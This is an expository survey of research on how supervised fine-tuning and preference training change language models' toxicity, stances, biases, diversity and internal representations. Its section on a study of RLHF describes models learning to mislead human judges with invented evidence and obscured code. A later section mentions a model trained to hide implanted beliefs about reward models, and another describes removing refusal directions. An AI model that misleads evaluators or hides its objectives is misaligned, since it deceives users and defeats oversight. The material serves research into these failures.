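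Two training stages can have opposite effects on toxicity even when they use the same data. The detector rated 5.7% of the chosen answers and 8.6% of the rejected ones as highly toxic. SFT imitates the chosen answers, including the toxic ones, while PPO and DPO learn from the difference between the two answers in each pair, which usually favours the less toxic one.

SFT accounts for a large share of the other results, but it also reflects people's preferences, because its training examples were the responses that labellers had preferred in paired comparisons.

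### Opinions and neutrality

A model's stance on public questions also seems to come largely from SFT. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters at many checkpoints during training. They used 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 of the classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

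SFT on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised Llama 3 3B's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points within the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset of tasks, raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points and left the neutral share almost unchanged. These shifts match the datasets, since about 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat are neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca are supportive. GPT-3.5 had gone through preference training, so the model trained on WildChat may have imitated a habit that GPT-3.5 learned that way.

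Bhatia and colleagues then continued training the SFT checkpoints with PPO, DPO or SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the comparison with a starting model. They report minimal or no drift on two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH, which is slightly too strong given their own figures. Training on UltraFeedback raised the share of supportive answers on climate change by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO, more than Alpaca had added on immigration.

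Stances may have moved so little because the chosen and rejected answers usually take the same side and differ in length, tone or wording. To test this, researchers had another model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they labelled the supporting answers as chosen, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support for immigration by 53 points and SimPO by 15. When they swapped the labels, DPO moved the model towards opposition, but only part of the way. The answers were the same in both runs, so the labels must have caused the difference in results.

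PPO hardly moved the model in either direction, even though it has the same objective as DPO. The strength of the KL penalty probably explains this, because a smaller β allowed larger shifts.

SFT also accounts for most of the change in some much larger models. In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, trained them with SFT alone and compared them with the finished products. The two sets scored similarly on refusals, answers to harmful requests, ethical dilemmas and cheating in a coding task. The team had not expected this, and it limits the claim to Gemini. As with HH and WildChat, however, the SFT data may itself have reflected preferences.

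Many users know chat models for setting out both sides of a political question. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 unfinished sentences to Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version. The base model took sides, but not always the same one. It wrote that Medicare for All would be a disaster for the American people, and it called access to abortion a right. It described the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the Foundation's own voice. The Instruct model introduced the Foundation as conservative and listed its positions. It called abortion a complex and sensitive topic, then gave the arguments for and against.

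This is a change in substance, because someone who wanted a verdict gets a summary of views instead. The change may not be limited to politics. As a control, Tam uses a sentence about the best way to cook a steak. The base model recommended searing the steak and finishing it in the oven, while the Instruct model called it a matter of personal preference and began a list of methods. Tam considers the two answers similar, but the Instruct model's answer seems to show the same reluctance to commit.

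Several earlier studies found that chat models lean left, typically using questionnaires that force a model to agree or disagree. Tam proposes that a model can lean left when it has to choose and still give balanced answers when it doesn't. This would reconcile the findings, although open-ended sentences can't test how a model answers when it has to choose.

Tam attributes the balance to "alignment training", which for Llama 3.1 meant several rounds of SFT, rejection sampling and DPO. The comparison can't show which of these methods produced the balance, but WildChat's effect on Llama 3 3B suggests that SFT alone could have done so.

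### Racial bias in judgments and in associations

A model can agree with a stereotype when asked, or it can associate people with certain traits without any mention of race. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, studied the second kind, covert bias, with a method adapted from sociolinguistics. They took tweets in African American English, paired them with versions in Standard American English that meant the same, and put each into a frame such as "He says '…'. He is". They then read off the probability that the model gave to each of a list of traits as the next word. The score for a trait is

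score = average of log [P(trait after African American English) / P(trait after Standard American English)]

A score of zero means the dialect makes no difference, and a score of 0.7 means the trait is about twice as probable after African American English. To measure overt bias, the researchers named the racial group instead of using dialect.

Earlier studies found the strongest covert bias in finished chat models but didn't compare the models before and after preference training. Barnhart and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B using DPO, ORPO (which needs no separate starting model) and RLOO (a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt). They applied each method directly to the base model, so SFT couldn't have caused any change.

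The base model associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with Standard American English. None of the three methods changed this pattern much. Overt associations appeared to change more, but those measurements are noisy because there are few names for a racial group to use in the prompts.

In another comparison, DPO on the base model raised the trait scores by 0.175 on average, which makes a trait about 19% more probable after African American English relative to the standard dialect. With SFT first, the average change was 0.053, or about 5%. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that SFT "calcifies" a model's biases. They trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of adjustable parameters, and their preference data wasn't written to address dialect, so it isn't very surprising that covert associations stayed mostly unchanged.

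Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct had much more training, using a mix of SFT and preference methods. Its pattern was flatter, but it associated nearly every trait with Standard American English. Barnhart and colleagues interpreted this as a new bias. The result could also mean that the model had become less likely to produce any adjective on the list, good or bad, after a tweet in dialect.

These small changes seem hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' finding that agreement with stereotypes doubled. Both groups used HH for preference training, so the preference data is unlikely to explain the difference. The models differed, but what the tests measured probably matters more. Li and colleagues asked for a judgment, which a habit of agreeing can change. Barnhart and colleagues measured associations in the model's predictions, without asking it to agree with anything.

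### Wrong answers that became more convincing

If people judge answers by how convincing they look, a model could get more reward by becoming more convincing without becoming more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens in ordinary training. To isolate the effect of the preference stage, it compared SFT models with the same models after PPO.

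In the reading task, Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with two reward models, one trained on users' votes on Arena and the other on people's judgments of arguments in this kind of task. In the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote solutions and received a reward if they passed the two simplest tests for the problem. A solution counted as correct only if it passed all the tests, about 34 on average.

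Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers, with three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could run them. The judges didn't know which version of the model had produced each answer or program.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after PPO | Wrong answers accepted, before and after PPO |
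|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three settings. In the first, it fell from about 52% to about 50%, where guessing would give 50%. The last column includes only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. On those questions in the first setting, judges accepted about 47% of answers before PPO and 70% after.

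The judges' comments help to explain the rise. Before PPO, the reading model sometimes argued for answer A and then defended B, or made up irrelevant evidence. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence more believable. In one example it supplied economic statistics, and a judge cited them as a reason to agree. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges relied on their own quick tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

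The model's final choice was wrong both times, but a consistent argument with figures and quotations led more people to believe it. Someone who rated only fluency would record an improvement in style, even though the user was left with a false belief. The change in substance came only partly through style, because the invented statistics also added new false claims.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined that paper's code and found serious problems with the claim that its training was ordinary. The code cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the reading examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. The reward models received only a question, two possible answers and an argument, without the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding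 right but could not check it against the text. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model ended up giving the same letter, A or B, in about 98% of its answers. The original SFT checkpoint already chose B 88.5% of the time.

They then fixed the setup that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts longer texts, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during PPO. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the improvement. But accuracy didn't fall as the reward rose, which suggests that the original result also depended on the older model or the way it answered.

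Wen and colleagues defended the limits as realistic, because human judges also lack the time to check long texts. That reasonably describes some feedback, but their paper hadn't mentioned that the reward models didn't have the passage, and readers had assumed the setup was standard.

The criticism leaves part of the finding intact. Human judges did accept more wrong answers after this PPO training, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. A model that is right 72% of the time might still be more persuasive than before when it is wrong. They also didn't retrain the programming model, for which the code truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens. That limit could itself encourage dense programs.

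The original experiment is therefore good evidence of what can happen when a reward signal can't detect whether an answer is true, but poor evidence of how often this happens when the reward model has the relevant text. An additional run by Wen and colleagues supports this reading. When they rewarded actual correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. Chandna and colleagues accept the general danger of training on approval and note that it has appeared in products trained on users' feedback. GPT-4o's flattery is the best-known example.

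### A narrower range of answers

Preference training may also reduce the variety of a model's answers, even when each answer is acceptable. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024, first released in 2023) compared the stages of training and found less variety after RLHF than after SFT. They measured variety of wording, topic and logic, both among answers to one prompt and among answers to different prompts. In examples from a talk by Kirk and Mediratta, the SFT outputs opened in many ways ("Could you help", "I'm thinking", "So what is"), while the RLHF outputs repeatedly opened with "Please help" and "Please assist me". However, the RLHF models coped better than the SFT models with prompts unlike those in training.

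The repetition can extend to ideas. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of a request for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative. Three sampled stories all featured a Dr. Amelia, with an elderly father in one, an ailing father in another and an ailing grandmother in the third. One would expect this, because the formula for the optimum magnifies small differences in reward.

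Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the narrowing as it happens, token by token. Their branching factor is the effective number of plausible next tokens:

B = exp(average entropy per token)

Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are. If four tokens are equally likely at every step, B is 4. If one token has a 90% probability and another has 10%, B is about 1.4, even though two continuations are possible.

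On tasks including exam questions, news writing and stories, chat models usually had a branching factor two to five times lower than their base models. The gap was widest at the beginning of an answer, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. Most of these comparisons measure the combined effect of SFT and preference training.

The branching factor also tends to fall as an answer goes on, in both base and chat models. To find out why, Yang and colleagues replaced the first part of a model's text with random tokens. The branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued from its own words. So some of the narrowing within an answer comes from the model following what it has already written, and later training sets how narrow the range is at the start.

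A narrow range of answers has practical benefits. On science and mathematics questions, the base model Llama 3 70B scored 78.0% with cautious sampling but only 63.5% with the freest sampling tested. The Instruct version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B Instruct dropped from 63.0% to 50.5%, though its base model lost even more. This stability is useful to someone who wants a correct calculation, but probably not to someone who wants ten different stories.

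### How a few words narrow what follows

Yang and colleagues suspected that later training creates little of this narrowness from scratch. They thought it steers the model towards stylistic tokens such as "Sure", after which the base model also has few plausible continuations. They tested this with Fei and colleagues' nudging method, using Llama 3 8B Instruct to supply occasional words to the Llama 3 70B base model.

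Most of these words came early in the answer, and the large base model's branching factor fell as it continued from them. Its parameters hadn't changed, so it must already have been able to produce this narrower range of continuations. This fits the token-shift measurements, in which chat and base models differ mainly near the start of an answer.

However, the small model could supply any word, not only stylistic ones. The experiment therefore shows that a few words from a chat model can narrow what follows, but it is weaker evidence that style alone does so. A stylistic word can also rule out particular content, as "Sorry" did in the shed lock example.

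### Which stage reduces variety?

Slocum and colleagues hold that RLHF and DPO reduce diversity and that SFT does not. The branching factor gives a different answer. For story writing, Yang and colleagues compared released checkpoints of OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI:

| Model | Fall in branching factor from SFT | Fall from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
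| OLMo 2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

SFT had the larger effect in the smaller model, and DPO had the larger effect in the larger model. Size might explain this, but two models are too few to establish that, and their training recipes may have differed in other ways. In a third set of checkpoints, from an open RLHF project, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Applying either DPO or PPO after SFT lowered it only slightly further, to 2.17.

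The studies disagree partly because they use different baselines. Kirk and colleagues found less variety after RLHF than after SFT, which is compatible with a large earlier loss between the base model and SFT. The studies also measure different kinds of variety. A model can have many plausible next words at each step and still tell the same story every time, or it can choose early between very different stories and have few plausible continuations afterwards. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* supports this explanation. It measured token-level variety and variety among whole outputs separately, in a controlled series of models, and found that SFT and reward-based training affected the two differently.

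The range of answers also depends on the method of preference training. In the open RLHF project, a version of DPO that repeatedly collected preferences on the model's latest answers kept more of that range than ordinary DPO. Yang and colleagues think fresh answers may expose the model to possibilities that a fixed set of pairs leaves out, but they didn't test this explanation separately.

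## What changes inside the model

Comparing outputs can show that a model has stopped swearing or started refusing, but not whether it has lost the old ability or only stopped using it. Some researchers therefore study the model's internal activity instead. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers for every token, and later layers build on these lists. Researchers can compare the numbers between two versions of a model, or overwrite some of them during a run and see how the output changes.

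### Where a model keeps its facts

If later training mainly selects a format, a model's knowledge should stay where it was stored during pretraining. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* by comparing the base models of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with their SFT and finished Instruct versions. For Llama, the SFT version came from the Tülu 3 project and the Instruct version from Meta. These were trained separately from the same base model, so the differences between them don't isolate the effect of preference training.

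To find where a model uses a fact, the researchers used activation patching, which takes three runs. The model first reads a few worked examples and a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and answers TRUE. It then reads a false statement, "The city of Seattle is in France", and answers FALSE. In the third run it reads the false statement again, but the researchers overwrite the numbers at one layer and one token with those from the true run. They score the result as

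log [P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)]

A high score means that the answer depends on information in the activations at that layer and token. Repeating the measurement for every layer and token shows where the model uses the fact.

Llama's base and Instruct models had almost identical maps, with correlations from 0.981 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements. Correlations between the base and SFT models were about as high. The correlation was close to 0.998 even for the set that contained facts from the SFT data. In every model, the positions that mattered most were the subject ("Paris"), the object ("France") and the last token.

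Some of this agreement was inevitable, because overwriting "Seattle" with "Paris" in an early layer amounts to changing the question, and any model that can answer the question will respond to that change. The researchers also set the weaker half of each map's range to zero, so the correlations mostly describe the few strongest locations. The maps still differed by up to half of the scale at individual locations.

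When Du and colleagues copied activations from the base model into a later model, the answer almost always changed as it would have with the later model's own activations. Copying in the other direction often failed. The later models could therefore still use the base model's representations of facts, but they had also developed representations that the base model couldn't use.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of SFT by comparing base models with their SFT checkpoints, at sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters. It measured how similarly two models arrange the same texts, where 1 means identically. For OLMo 2 32B, the similarity stayed above 0.98 through the first 56 layers, then fell to about 0.94 at the last. This agrees with the finding that a correction to the last layer can reproduce much of a chat model's behaviour.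 However, the middle layers could still contain a few important changes despite the high overall similarity.

### A stable direction for truth and a new one for refusal

Du and colleagues also looked for a simple internal signal of whether a statement is true:

truth direction = average activity on true statements − average activity on false statements

The base, SFT and Instruct models had very similar truth directions. A classifier built from the base model's direction could sort the Instruct model's internal activity into true and false with 81–99% accuracy, depending on the topic, which was within four percentage points of a classifier built from the Instruct model itself. Adding the base model's direction to the Instruct model's activity, or subtracting it, flipped the Instruct model's answers about as well as its own direction did.

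This result concerns short, unambiguous statements that the model has to label. A model could keep the same truth direction and still tell users what they want to hear, so the result is compatible with the drop in truthfulness that Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju measured after SFT and preference training.

The researchers found a refusal direction in the same way, by subtracting the average activity on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. They then removed it while the model read harmful requests, or added it while the model read harmless ones. The table gives the share of Llama's answers that opened with a phrase such as "I can't" or "I am sorry", with 100 prompts of each kind:

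| Requests and intervention | Base | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no intervention | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful, model's own direction removed | 17% | 79% | 1% |
| Harmful, SFT model's direction removed | – | – | 36% |
| Harmful, base model's direction removed | – | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless, no intervention | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmless, model's own direction added | 59% | 100% | 100% |
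| Harmless, SFT model's direction added | – | – | 98% |
| Harmless, base model's direction added | – | 85% | 8% |

The Instruct model's refusals depended almost entirely on a direction that had little in common with the base model's. Du and colleagues conclude that later training changes the refusal direction, which is right for the Instruct model but a little too simple for the SFT model. The base model's direction still made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests. Removing the SFT model's own direction stopped only a fifth of its refusals, so it must have had other ways to refuse. The SFT model's direction also worked fairly well in the Instruct model, so two separate training recipes apparently produced related mechanisms.

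The score counts only opening phrases, so a model that declined in unusual words would count as complying.

Earlier work cited by Du and colleagues found that a chat model's refusal direction also causes refusals when researchers add it to the base model. The base model can evidently respond to such a signal, even if it rarely produces one. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) partly explains where the signal comes from. Training OLMo 2 1B Instruct to imitate the first token of a refusal, as SFT does, changed its internal activity in ways that partly matched its refusal direction.

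In these experiments, later training mostly preserves two parts of what this report calls substance, factual knowledge and the internal signal of truth, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict. It changes a third part, the decision whether to help, and the new internal signal for that decision is more than a choice of format. The change may still be small, since a single direction was enough to switch the Instruct model's refusals on and off.

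### Toxic language that DPO left in place

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) examined what happens to an unwanted ability when preference training suppresses it. They applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter base model from 2019, without first applying SFT. Each preference pair contained a toxic and a nontoxic continuation of a sentence from Wikipedia.

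Each neuron in a layer adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activity, multiplied by how active the neuron is. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose vectors make insults and obscenities more likely. DPO reduced the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts that tend to provoke abuse. Given "You are such a piece of", the original model continued with an obscenity, while the trained one wrote "work" and went on to praise it. The obscenity was still the trained model's third most likely next word.

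DPO had hardly changed the toxic vectors or any other part of the network. But many tiny adjustments in earlier layers added up to a shift in the activity reaching the toxic neurons, which left them less active. To confirm this, the researchers made seven of the toxic neurons ten times as sensitive to their input. The toxicity score went back up to 0.458, so DPO had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text without removing it.

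Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that lower activity in toxic neurons explains only a small part of how DPO reduces toxicity. They repeated the DPO training on GPT-2 medium and three newer base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each original model, they then set only the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO activity. This produced 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, with the highest figure for GPT-2.

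The rest came from small shifts across the whole network. Slightly more than half of all neurons moved the model away from toxicity, and the others moved it towards toxicity by a smaller total amount. Yang and colleagues sorted the helpful neurons into four groups, according to whether their vectors promote or oppose toxic language and whether their activity was positive or negative. Setting all four groups to their activity after DPO reduced toxicity nearly as much as DPO did, or more. This is not very surprising, because the groups together included every neuron that had moved the model away from toxicity.

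A better test of their explanation used only the original models, before DPO training. They changed the activity of 55% of the neurons in a model by just 1% each, reducing it in neurons that promote toxic language and increasing it in neurons that counteract such language. In all four models, toxicity fell at least as much as it had with DPO, although the text matched reference passages slightly less well.

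The two studies reach different conclusions about how much the toxic neurons matter, but both indicate that the model can still produce toxic text after training. Lee and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model favours many small changes over a few large ones, but they didn't test this. Their preference pairs differed mainly in toxicity. Ordinary pairs differ in many ways at once, so the same training method may have less uniform effects on a real assistant.

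### One dictionary for two models

Studies of truth, refusal or toxicity start with a behaviour researchers already have in mind, but model diffing, the search for systematic differences between two models, doesn't have to. Many of its methods rely on features, which are directions in a model's internal activity that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of features and represents the activity at each token as a sum of only a few of them.

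A crosscoder learns one such dictionary for two models together. Each feature j has a single activation f for a given text, shared by both models, but a separate vector d for each:

base activity ≈ sum over j of f(j) × d(j, base)

chat activity ≈ sum over j of f(j) × d(j, chat)

(Both sums also include a constant.) If a concept exists only in the chat model, its base vector is of no use and should shrink to nothing. The usual measure therefore compares the lengths, or norms, of the two vectors:

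relative norm = ½ × [1 + (length in chat − length in base) / (the greater of the two lengths)]

The value is 0.5 when the two vectors have equal lengths, 1 when the base vector has length zero, and 0 when the chat vector does. If the lengths are 1 in the chat model and 0.05 in the base model, the value is 0.975, and researchers would label the feature "chat-only".

That label can be wrong, as Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. To keep descriptions short, early crosscoders penalized each active feature in proportion to the combined length of its base and chat vectors. Suppose both models represent whether a text is a recipe, but the base model does so more weakly. A short base vector would improve the description only slightly and add to the penalty, so training may reduce it to zero. The recipe feature then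 looks new in the chat model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses a different feature for the same concept in each model. It might learn one recipe feature for the chat model and a duplicate for the base model. The penalty for the pair is the same as for one shared feature, so it doesn't discourage the split. The researchers found pairs of supposedly chat-only and base-only features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

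Both artefacts can be detected by rescaling a chat-only feature's chat vector and checking how well it describes the base model's activity. In a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, most of the 3,176 features that an early-style crosscoder had labelled chat-only turned out to be present in the base model too.

A different training rule, BatchTopK, largely solved the problem. It keeps only the strongest features across a batch of texts and doesn't penalize the length of the vectors. Training therefore doesn't push useful base vectors to zero, and it discourages duplicate features because they take up some of the limited number of active places. This crosscoder labelled fewer features chat-only, but most of those labels were correct.

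### What was new in Gemma's chat model

Most of the genuinely chat-only features had clear meanings. One had an activation of 57 after the question "When were you scared?" but only 16 after "When are people scared?", so it mainly detected personal questions addressed to the model. Another activated when a user stated something false. Others corresponded to jokes, missing information, or the answer length a user wanted.

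Several features related to refusal had different triggers. One was active on requests for harmful instructions. Another had an activation of 48 after a user expressed dislike of French people and zero after a question about how to build a bomb. These results would be consistent with the single refusal direction in Llama's Instruct model if separate features recognised different kinds of request and then fed into a common signal to refuse, but neither study tested this.

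Most of these features are hard to describe as style because they depend on what the user has said. They resemble the "in situation X" part of a learned rule such as "in situation X, do Y". To establish that a feature also leads the model to do Y, researchers have to change the feature and observe the model's behaviour.

Minder and colleagues tested large groups of features by adding them to the base model's activity in the middle of the network and letting the remaining layers of the chat model finish the computation. Over nine tokens near the start of an answer, adding the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked features in the BatchTopK crosscoder removed 50% of the difference from the chat model's predictions, compared with 6% for the less specific half.

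Using the whole dictionary removed 78% of the difference near the start of answers, but only 59% over full answers, where the activity the crosscoder failed to describe mattered at least as much as the activity it described. Crosscoders therefore seem better at capturing how an answer begins than how it continues.

About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Copying the chat model's activity at these tokens alone worked about as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the features. Much of what distinguishes the chat model is therefore present just before it begins to answer, which helps explain why its first few words differ so much from the base model's.

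Gemma's chat model went through both SFT and preference training, so none of these features can be attributed to one stage. A crosscoder also can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now appears in different situations. The researchers studied only the middle layer of a small model in detail, although they saw the same artefacts in Llama 3 models.

### Finding differences nobody thought to test for

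Even with better training rules, a crosscoder tends to favour features that both models share, because one shared feature helps to describe two models at once. To counter this, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserved some of the crosscoder's features for each model alone. On artificial data with known answers, their version found more of the concepts unique to one model, but it also raised more false alarms. They consider this a good trade-off for safety checks, where missing a real difference is worse than investigating a false one.

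Researchers comparing OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a model from DeepSeek found a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Strengthening or weakening it switched the refusals on or off, so in this case they connected a feature to a behaviour. But the two models had different developers, architectures and training data, so the researchers can't tell from this comparison which of these produced the feature. They also used a language model to rate how similar the effects of features were in different models, and checked 25 of these ratings by hand.

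Having a language model read two models' answers may sometimes be enough to find how the models differ. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with one based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Both methods examine the two models' answers, not their internals. In the simpler method, a language model lists the differences between the answers to each of 1,000 real user prompts, and software groups the recurring ones. In the other, a third model reads the same answers, and an SAE finds features that are active more often on one model's text.

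The differences found by the plain comparison and the SAE method held up about equally well on new prompts, but the plain comparison usually gave more useful descriptions. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, it found that the newer one used tables to organise information, while the SAE method found more pipe and hyphen characters. A direct count confirmed the change, with tables in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's.

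The methods were less reliable at finding differences of substance. They did detect harmful advice from a model that the researchers had trained on risky financial advice, even though this difference appeared on only 3.4% of prompts. Both methods failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to assume that its user was a woman. The assumption was never explicit in the answers, so reading them would not have revealed it. Language models judged whether the proposed differences were real, and Kempf and colleagues warn that such judges can be unreliable.

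Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, looked for traces in the probabilities of words that a model doesn't choose. Both models read ordinary web text that has nothing to do with the training. At each position, the researchers subtract the base model's score for every possible next token from the fine-tuned model's score:

difference for token v = score of v after training − score of v before training

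Researchers record the 100 tokens whose scores rise most after fine-tuning, repeat this at about 30,000 positions, and rank tokens by how often they appear in the top 100. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in the middle of an unrelated news story. The increase can be far too small for the word ever to appear in an answer, but counting across many positions reveals it.

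The method did better than an earlier one based on average differences in internal activity, including when the developers had diluted the special training data with twice as much ordinary text. The researchers also tried it on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that others had taught 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, then trained to hide those beliefs. The top tokens included words related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" matched the belief that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them.

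Kocher and colleagues already had the list of beliefs when they made these matches. An auditor who saw only "chocolate" would know where to look, but not what rule the model followed. The results also depended on the reference text, since words for colours appeared only when that text was Spanish or multilingual.

A variation on Diff Mining sorts the tokens into groups that rise together. For a model trained on false facts about baking and about comments in computer code, one group contained words about cakes and another words about programming. A third contained almost only fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. Diff Mining can therefore pick up both the subject of the training and its style. It requires the two models to divide text into the same tokens, and most of its tests used training on a narrow subject. Ordinary preference training is broader, so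 its traces may be harder to interpret.

### From an internal difference to its cause

Even a reliable internal difference doesn't show which training stage or reward produced it. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, came closer to isolating the effects of preference training. They trained copies of three finished assistants, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using six preference methods and versions of the UltraFeedback data. Copies of the same assistant shared their earlier training, so it couldn't explain the differences between them.

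The researchers measured how easily a simple classifier could tell chosen from rejected answers using the model's internal activity. PPO and SimPO left this mostly unchanged. GRPO and KTO, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad, made the answers easier to tell apart. In the Llama and Qwen models, DPO and ORPO made them harder to tell apart. DPO changed the directions of features that the model shared with its starting version, while ORPO weakened those features.

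ORPO's result may reflect damage to the model more than a characteristic effect of the method, because ORPO cut the Llama model's MT-Bench score from 6.33 to 2.12. The other five methods left that score between 6.23 and 6.62, even though they changed the model's internals in quite different ways. The effects also varied between the three models, so a finding about what DPO does inside Llama may not apply to Qwen, let alone to a much larger system.

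A change that appears during preference training can also depend on earlier training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six versions of a model that differed in the last part of pretraining. After SFT, all six were within a few percentage points of one another in refusals, general ability and instruction following. Training them with the same DPO recipe then made their refusal rates diverge. Relative to the variation between repeated runs, the differences in refusal were a little over twice as large as after SFT. All six versions used the same preference data, so the data can't explain the divergence. To attribute a new refusal habit to a particular reward, researchers would have to change that reward while keeping pretraining fixed.

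## What preference data and reward models reward

Tracing a model's habit to a reward requires knowing what the reward favours, which is hard to tell from preference pairs. Each pair records which answer a person chose but not why. The two answers usually differ in length, tone, layout and content, and any of these differences could have decided the choice. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. People assume that the student wanted small classes, not a name that comes earlier in the alphabet. The Bradley-Terry formula makes no such assumption and treats every difference between the options as an equally plausible reason.

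A reward model fitted to such choices can therefore learn to favour things that labellers never meant to reward, and it can miss things they cared about. Researchers have audited both the labels and the reward models, and the results don't always agree.

### Finding the preferences in a dataset

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding which features of an answer are associated with being chosen, without deciding in advance what to look for. One example is the question of whether a hot dog is a sandwich. Answer A might be "it depends on your beliefs", with a few emojis, and answer B might be "yes, because it is meat in a split roll".

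An embedding model first turns each answer into a long list of numbers that reflects its meaning and manner. The researchers then subtract one list from the other:

difference = embedding of answer A − embedding of answer B

What the answers share, such as the subject of hot dogs, mostly cancels out. A separate SAE for each dataset learns to represent these differences with 32 features, about four of which are active for any one pair.

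Next, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes the feature, for example as "uses emojis". Another language model then uses the description to mark which answer in each of 300 other pairs has more of the feature. The researchers keep the description only if these marks correlate with the feature's actual activity.

Only the last step uses the human choices. For each feature, the researchers fit a logistic regression:

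P(A chosen) = σ(a + b × feature + c × difference in word count)

Here σ converts any number into a probability, and b measures how much the feature helps or hurts an answer when length is held constant. If the word count were left out, features that just reflect length would appear to be separate preferences. b is then converted into a change in win rate, in percentage points.

The first two steps limit what a dataset can teach, because people can't express a preference about refusals if both answers in every pair refuse. In PRISM and Community Alignment, people received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models, and its pairs differ mainly in tone and in whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from a single model that was prompted for four answers with diverse values, and its pairs differ more in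 content. The choice of candidate answers therefore partly determines whether preference training can affect style or substance. Similarly, Bhatia and colleagues found that models' stances changed far more when the two answers in each pair took opposite sides.

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets: Arena votes, Community Alignment, HH, PRISM, Reddit votes, PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tülu 3 preference data. They removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. Their findings therefore concern advice, opinion and conversation, and can't show how much labellers value a right answer in mathematics.

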